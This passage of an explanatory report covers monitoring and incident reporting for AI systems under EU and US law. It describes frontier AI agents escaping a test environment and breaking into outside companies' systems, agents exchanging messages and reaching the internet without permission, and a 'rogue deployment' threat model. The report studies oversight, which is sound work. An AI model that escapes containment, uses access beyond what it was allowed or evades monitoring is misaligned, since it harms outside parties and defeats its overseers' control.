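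The study covered one hospital system, and the results depend partly on how researchers define the onset of sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But a hospital that relied on Epic's published figures would have had no warning that it needed to check the model on its own patients.

In 2022 Epic revised the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data. The old version had used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could raise the score of a patient whom doctors were already treating. In a 2024 study of the original model, Michigan researchers excluded scores from after doctors had started to suspect sepsis, and the model did no better than chance on the rest. The 2021 figures are therefore weak evidence about the version that Epic sells now, which needs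 its own tests. The FDA authorised another company's sepsis tool in 2024.

From January 2025, a federal rule also required suppliers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested such models. At the end of that year, the government proposed dropping the requirement.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 72, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be in proportion to the risk.

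The provider must monitor the system according to a written plan. This plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the system goes on sale. A company that already has such a plan under medical device law can add the AI Act's elements to it, provided the protection is equivalent.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the deployer has to meet the reporting deadlines itself.

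Providers and deployers usually each have only part of the evidence. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The agency knows whom it interviewed and hired, but if the tool treats women badly, the agency can't tell whether the same happens at other agencies. The provider can compare customers but may never learn who got a job. Article 72 of the EU AI Act mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so a careful provider would require data sharing in its contracts.

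The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change control plan. A provider generally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes it foresaw in its initial assessment do not count as one. The maker of the recruitment tool could therefore describe its yearly retraining in advance, with tests and limits, much as the maker of the X-ray device did.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

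Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened, whether the system caused the harm directly or indirectly.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
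| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are upper limits. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. Where applicable, the reporting period starts when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an emergency call centre learns on 3 March that a caller died after its AI system gave the call a low priority, the report is due by 13 March, even if the centre takes a week to tell the provider. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

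The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Engineers who need to restore an earlier version quickly to protect people should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty one.

Some companies have narrower reporting duties. The maker of the X-ray device would report a patient's death under medical device law and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to a bank if other EU law already gives it equivalent reporting duties. Some providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, but this does not apply to banks' financial services or to regulated products.

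All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. If the bank never checked its credit model, C-12, for discrimination, the 15-day period would never start, though the bank could still breach Article 72 by not checking.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of the rules for high-risk systems would originally have applied from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, moved the dates:

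| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need approval under EU law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that difficulties with technical standards helped drive the delay.

The amendment postpones the part of the Act that includes Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the duties to monitor and report are already in force, but they seem to cover no systems until the classification rules apply. It would be risky for a provider to assume, without legal advice, either that these duties already apply to it or that they do not.

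The amendment also weakened the template for monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of what each plan had to contain, by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has to publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027 instead. This gives providers more flexibility, and a company that makes both exam-marking software and hiring tools may well need a different plan for each. But providers will have only three months between the template and the first deadline, so one that waits for the template before deciding what to log will probably start too late. Authorities will also find it harder to compare plans that don't share a format.

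### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Critics of the delay say it gives companies 16 more months, or 12 for regulated products, to launch systems that may stay outside the rules indefinitely. For example, a recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might never need a monitoring plan, while an identical tool that goes on sale in January 2028 would need one.

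The exemption could also discourage thorough repairs. Suppose the provider of the older tool finds that it ranks disabled applicants too low. A redesign might bring the tool under the Act, but a small patch would not, so the provider has a reason to choose the patch even if it works less well.

Product law often exempts older goods because a manufacturer can't easily redesign machines it has already sold. This reason is weaker for software that the provider still runs and updates every month. But with such frequent updates, few systems may stay exempt for long. A tool built on a language model will probably need a new model within a year or two, though it isn't clear that every replacement would count as a significant change.

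Other laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety apply whatever the launch date. The exemption therefore leaves a smaller gap for medical devices, which already need monitoring under their own rules, and a larger one for hiring and education. Public bodies benefit less from the exemption, because providers and deployers of systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. If the bank put C-12 into use in the EU before December 2027, it might have no duties under the Act for years, but its customers would face the same risk of an unfair refusal.

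### The Cruise collision

Reporting rules also depend on companies telling regulators what they know. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

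The car had recorded all of this. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, according to an investigation by a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video in meetings with regulators and rely on it to show what had happened. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to the road safety regulator NHTSA also left out the dragging.

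The law firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators over the video, but Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. An incomplete first report is reasonable when a company doesn't yet have the facts, and Article 73 allows for one, but Cruise already had the most important fact and left it out. The bank could guard against such omissions by having someone outside the team involved check each regulatory report against the log and sign a list of any known events the report leaves out.

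California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff.

The penalties in 2024 were small by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA also required it to report how many vehicles it operated and how far they travelled. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business still needed, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

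## How frontier AI developers organise it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to start monitoring them before launch. Their staff use unreleased models as agents that write code, run experiments and operate other software, often for hours without supervision and on the company's real computers. Some help to train the next model. A misbehaving agent could delete data or break into another company's systems before the model is released, whereas a bank's or carmaker's system usually can't hurt anyone until launch.

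METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed this danger using information from the developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that internal agents could plausibly have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep operating without the knowledge or approval of anyone at the company. These companies therefore need monitoring in place when a model first gets tools and network access, which may be partway through its training.

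### What OpenAI monitored in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intended. A language model read each session, including the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran, and OpenAI aimed to get serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups.

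Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to IT Brief UK. Staff deliberately testing the monitor triggered many of those alerts. No real session reached the top severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees themselves had reported.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because employees can only report what they notice. The bank would have the same problem if it tested its automated judge only on conversations that had led to complaints. The monitoring may also not have been fully independent, since OpenAI's main monitor was its most powerful model, which might be lenient with copies of itself. OpenAI partly addressed this by running several monitors, including older models, over the same sessions.

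The larger problem was that the 99.9% figure, though accurate, was a share of internal coding traffic only. It excluded many test and training runs in which models could also use tools, including the runs where the next serious incident happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The table shows what OpenAI's staff knew and did over time. Its sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for 27 June, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

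| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
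| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its part publicly |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. That alert came about seven weeks after the first team's observation. Each decision in between may have looked reasonable to those who made it, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests seems to have connected the available information. A single person responsible for the safety of all internal runs might have done so.

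According to OpenAI's technical report, research tests often ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products. Some safeguards had to be left out, since a test of hacking ability can't work if filters block the model's attempts to hack. But that reason doesn't apply to software that only watches and raises an alarm. In preliminary experiments, a reviewing model that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session the company checked.

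### What OpenAI added afterwards

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all runs that used tools. The company now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all tool use by the more capable Astra.

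In the new system, fast detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

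This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the on-call staff only had to decide that the test didn't need to stop. Under the August rule, if the alert had been highest priority, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong. But the word "expected" leaves some room for judgement, and the announcement, unlike the bank's rules, describes no automatic default if the teams fail to respond.

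OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between types of work. At that rate, a bank that spent $20,000 a month running its assistant would spend another $4,000 a month monitoring it, less than the cost of one fraud specialist.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers followed by a human response. The company tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. In an earlier test, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

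OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job needs permission to keep getting output from a model, and the system can withdraw that permission. If the system fails, output stops. The bank's escalation rules follow the same principle, because the safe outcome happens even if nobody is awake.

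A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), adds that the 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and that OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. Monitors can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. The system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

When people have to decide, the delay is much longer than 35 seconds. An alert may take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams may then use their full 30 minutes, so a run could continue for about an hour and still comply with the August rule. Stopping it within an hour would have been soon enough in July, when the intrusion developed over days. But Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, and software agents can also work very fast.

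In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, like those for automated vehicles, but the company called that an aspiration. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

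### Building in against adding later

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is probably the best evidence for monitoring every run from the start, but it deserves less weight because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they were likely to do well on that case.

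If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a run uses, stopping the run for two weeks wastes about as much computing as ten weeks of monitoring would have used. The comparison is rough. It ignores that OpenAI could use some of the idle computers for other work and spent part of the pause improving security, but it also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, the investigation and the work of moving research jobs one by one to safer environments. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

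OpenAI also had an advantage over a company starting from nothing, because it had been running monitors on its coding agents since the previous autumn and could extend that system within weeks. A bank that has built logging and a judge for one assistant will likewise find it much easier to cover a second.

More monitoring alone would not have fixed everything, because the tests continued even after the team in May and the security tool in June each detected something. Adding safeguards after the incident didn't end the problems either. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access.

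Early designs will need revising as models change. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An easy precaution for the bank is to define monitoring coverage by what a system can do. A rule that monitors anything able to block a real card includes a test copy that an engineer has connected to the real card system, which a rule that monitors only "the customer assistant" would leave out.

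### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It concentrates on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The framework requires an incident response plan with these steps:

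1. OpenAI learns of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press.
2. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.
3. Response teams contain the incident and establish its root cause, scope and impact.
4. The company fixes the underlying causes. It may also hold a retrospective "if needed".
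5. Staff check whether the law requires a report, and send it by the deadline.

The plan covers more than the incidents OpenAI must legally report, which is sensible because near misses often fall below the legal threshold. It also lists employee reports as a source. Yet around the time the plan was published, a team at OpenAI was noticing the first signs of the Hugging Face incident, and the people who handled the response in July never learned how significant those signs were. A company can test such a reporting channel by planting a report and seeing where it ends up.

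The second important record is a written justification of accepted risk. Before OpenAI deploys a model, it must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and name reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. Suppose it accepts the risk because the model's filters block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If users then share a trick that gets half of these requests through, the justification has failed, and someone has to decide again whether the risk is acceptable. The readings that reopen the bank's launch decision serve the same purpose.

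For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Further training, riskier uses or a serious incident could do this. Every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception seems too generous, since customers may keep using the old model long after the new one arrives, and the new model's release could be delayed.

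The public version contains few thresholds that an outsider could check. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it has. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the framework doesn't give an indicator or a limit for that monitoring.

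OpenAI's decisions follow an older document, its *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can't block a launch, so its influence depends on its standing, as it does for a bank's model validators. In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

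### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic describes much of its internal monitoring in sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model could secretly undermine the company's work and what would prevent that. The February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's frameworks, called for broader risk reports every three to six months and weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Regular reports make it easier to see how Anthropic's reasoning changes, but they bind the company less than a rule for when to pause development would.

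Axios reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. But between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models had been told the test was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models gave too little weight to evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

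To its credit, the review doesn't attribute everything to the configuration, but that is the easier part for an organisation to fix. Before each test, software can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and block the test if the connection succeeds. Test planners can also consider what would happen if the isolation failed and have monitoring ready for that case. The incidents weaken Anthropic's August argument, although they happened in security tests and don't show that its other training needed a pause.

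Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company conducts what it calls a safety case review. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A developer that waited until release might review a model only after its own engineers had used it for months.

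In September 2026, Google also confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Google seems to have published less than OpenAI about how much of its internal use it monitors and how quickly staff must respond.

The three companies differ partly in what outsiders can check. OpenAI has given some numbers, such as 30 minutes and 35 seconds, that an auditor could test with a planted alert. Judging an argument that the overall risk is low takes much more expertise. In September, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This reporting is voluntary, so the company chooses which cases to make public, except where the law decides.

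### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will cover similar companies. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

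| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
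| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Under the EU code, providers should submit a detailed report before a model goes on the market and manage risk throughout the model's life, but the code seems to have no equivalent of the regular summary on internal use.

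The retention rules cover documents more than raw logs. In California, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Signatories to the EU code must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and older versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have gone further by requiring developers to keep detailed test records for as long as a model was in use plus five years, but the governor's amendments brought the law closer to California's. A developer could follow these rules and still lack the session logs it needs to investigate an incident, so it has to decide for itself how long to keep those logs.

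Many serious events won't meet the legal definitions. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

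Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so it would probably have to fit the fourth category, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. If it did qualify, they could also dispute the deadline. The 15 days would have ended around mid-June if counted from late May, when one team saw the first signs, or on 3 August if counted from the alert on 19 July. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording when any employee first reports a concern and sending that report to someone who knows the legal definitions.

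SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who manage these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to update them every month on what the company has done. This could help someone whose warning hasn't been acted on, but it wouldn't help much if the employee didn't realise that an observation mattered.

### How outside reviewers score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed scoring so far, assessing 12 developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 21% for the criteria on risk treatment, which include continuous monitoring and comparing the results with preset thresholds. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every risk treatment criterion would have scored 54% on that part, so unrealistic standards don't fully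 explain the low scores.

Oversight inside the companies also scored poorly. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Some developers had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

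The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are less surprising for a field this young. The reviewers also scored companies' written commitments, more on whether they were present than on how good they were. A developer that monitors well but publishes little would therefore score worse than one with an excellent document and no working alarms. The study predates the Frontier Governance Framework and OpenAI's changes in August, so the scores are a poor guide to current practice, but the OpenAI framework still uses "as appropriate" and "if needed" at several important points.

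The wording of a framework also affects whether a developer can be fined. SB 53 lets California penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promises to pause within 30 minutes, a regulator can check the log to see whether it did. A promise to respond "as appropriate" is much harder to break, so a company worried about fines has a reason to prefer that wording.

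Testing the monitoring directly gives better evidence than scoring documents. METR (2026) reports that a staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise on OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. That exercise also found new vulnerabilities and led to a 61-page report for the company's staff. Most of the detail stays inside the companies, so outsiders can learn that someone has tested the monitoring but not how often it would miss a serious case.

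## What the evidence says about whether it works

The evidence is fairly good on how many organisations monitor their AI, thin on whether they find problems sooner, and very weak on whether fewer people get hurt. Each question needs its own evidence, because many organisations could monitor their AI and still learn about faults from customers, and even those that find faults early might not prevent much harm.

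### How many organisations monitor their AI

The best figures come from US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey that 2,253 hospitals answered in 2024, about half of those invited. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in their electronic records, 79% evaluated or monitored it after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. The survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, yet 18% didn't know whether their hospital did any evaluation or monitoring, so at most about 3% said it did none.

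Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the published figures don't distinguish monitoring by daily alarm from looking at a chart once a year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the records system. In this wider group, 53% monitored most or all of their models. About a third did not consistently carry out any of three checks: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after launch.

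Hospitals that monitored most of their models were also no more cautious about adopting generative AI. About 40% of them already had it, compared with 39% of the rest, but they were more likely to expect to adopt it within a year (39% compared with 18%).

In UK finance, written policies are much more common than monitoring. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 196 firms, and 105 of them completed the full version. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 94% of those 105 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. 80% had deployed AI agents, and 46% had systems that could carry out actions within set rules, as the invented bank's assistant does when it blocks a card. The regulators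 present the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Firms that answer a long survey from their regulator are probably better organised than average, so the share of all firms that monitor could be lower. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that an FCA paper earlier that month also found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

### New York City's audit law

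Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year and post a summary online. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next round, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

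Few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024. Those audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants.

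Nobody can tell how many of the missing employers broke the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the final version of the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and that employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

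The published audits are also weak evidence of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues found that most reported no results that would break the 0.8 rule, but many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and including them could change the result. In the example above, suppose another 40 women applied without stating their sex and none went through. The selection rate for women would then be 40 out of 140, or about 29%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.57. Some employers also replaced each old audit with the new one, which removed the earlier figures.

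The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. Viewed as a safety indicator, the ratio must be measured, but no result requires the employer to act. Other discrimination law still applies, but an applicant would have to find the audit and bring a case.

New York City enforced its AI hiring law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors judged this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 when they checked. The city accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises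 Improvements*. The law may still have changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that stopped using the tools, though this helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer.

### Whether monitoring finds problems sooner

The clearest comparison of detection methods comes from ordinary hospital care. A 2011 study in *Health Affairs* by David Classen and colleagues applied three methods to the same 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Trained reviewers, who searched the records for warning signs such as an antidote to a drug and then read further, found 354 of the 393 known cases of harm. An automated screen of billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four. The study shows that active searching finds far more problems, but it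 doesn't show that it finds them earlier, because the reviewers worked after patients had gone home.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 study of 1,921 workplace fraud cases found that schemes lasted roughly half as long and cost roughly half as much at organisations that analysed their own data for signs of fraud, though these organisations may simply be better run. Tips, mostly from employees, still exposed 43% of the cases, far more than any other method, so a bank with excellent dashboards would be making a mistake if it neglected its complaints line.

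For AI, the evidence consists mostly of individual failures. The Epic sepsis model ran in hundreds of hospitals before outside researchers showed that it missed two thirds of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that doctors hadn't noticed because they see one alert at a time and can't judge how a model performs across thousands of patients. The review also describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose patients for extra care, using past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the software gave Black patients lower priority. In both cases a fairly simple comparison of scores with outcomes exposed the fault, and the organisations using the software could have made that comparison years earlier. But researchers published these examples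 because they were striking, so they can't show how often routine monitoring would succeed.

Recall notices are little help in comparing monitoring with complaints as ways of finding faults, because they usually give the cause of a fault but not how the company found it. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, but that figure probably overstates how early faults appear, because a device authorised in 2023 had hardly had time for a late recall.

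Adverse event reports have larger gaps. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices may have worked well, or nobody may have noticed when they failed. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that about a quarter described events that might involve the AI, while a third contained too little information to tell. A doctor can easily report a broken screen, but a missed tumour may be found only months later, and nobody may connect it with the software.

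### Whether harm falls

No published study appears to have compared harm at organisations that monitored an AI system from launch with harm at similar organisations that did not. Such a study would be hard to interpret if it relied on the organisations' own figures, because organisations that look for harm find more of it. In the hospitals Classen studied, switching from voluntary reports to record reviews would have raised the number of known cases from four to 354 without making patients any less safe.

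Monitoring may also find that nothing has changed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in US hospitals, describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Knowing that a model's performance is stable is useful, but it prevents no measurable harm.

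The closest substitute for direct evidence comes from aviation. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies data from its aircraft after each flight and uses software to check for events such as an approach that was too fast. Analysts study the trends and may talk to the crew or change the training. International standards have required flight-data monitoring for large airliners since 2005. The FAA requires airlines to have safety management systems, which are broader than flight-data monitoring.

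Airline safety improved as these practices spread. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which government and industry use safety data to choose improvements, reports that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This figure compares risk before and after, with no control group. Airlines also installed better systems to warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft during those years, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the fall came from these practices.

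More careful reviews report less impressive results. In 2012, Matthew Thomas reviewed research on safety management systems for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau and found 37 relevant studies, only 19 of which used objective measures of safety. Many of the rest used staff's self-reported attitudes. The results tended to favour the systems but were inconsistent about which parts mattered.

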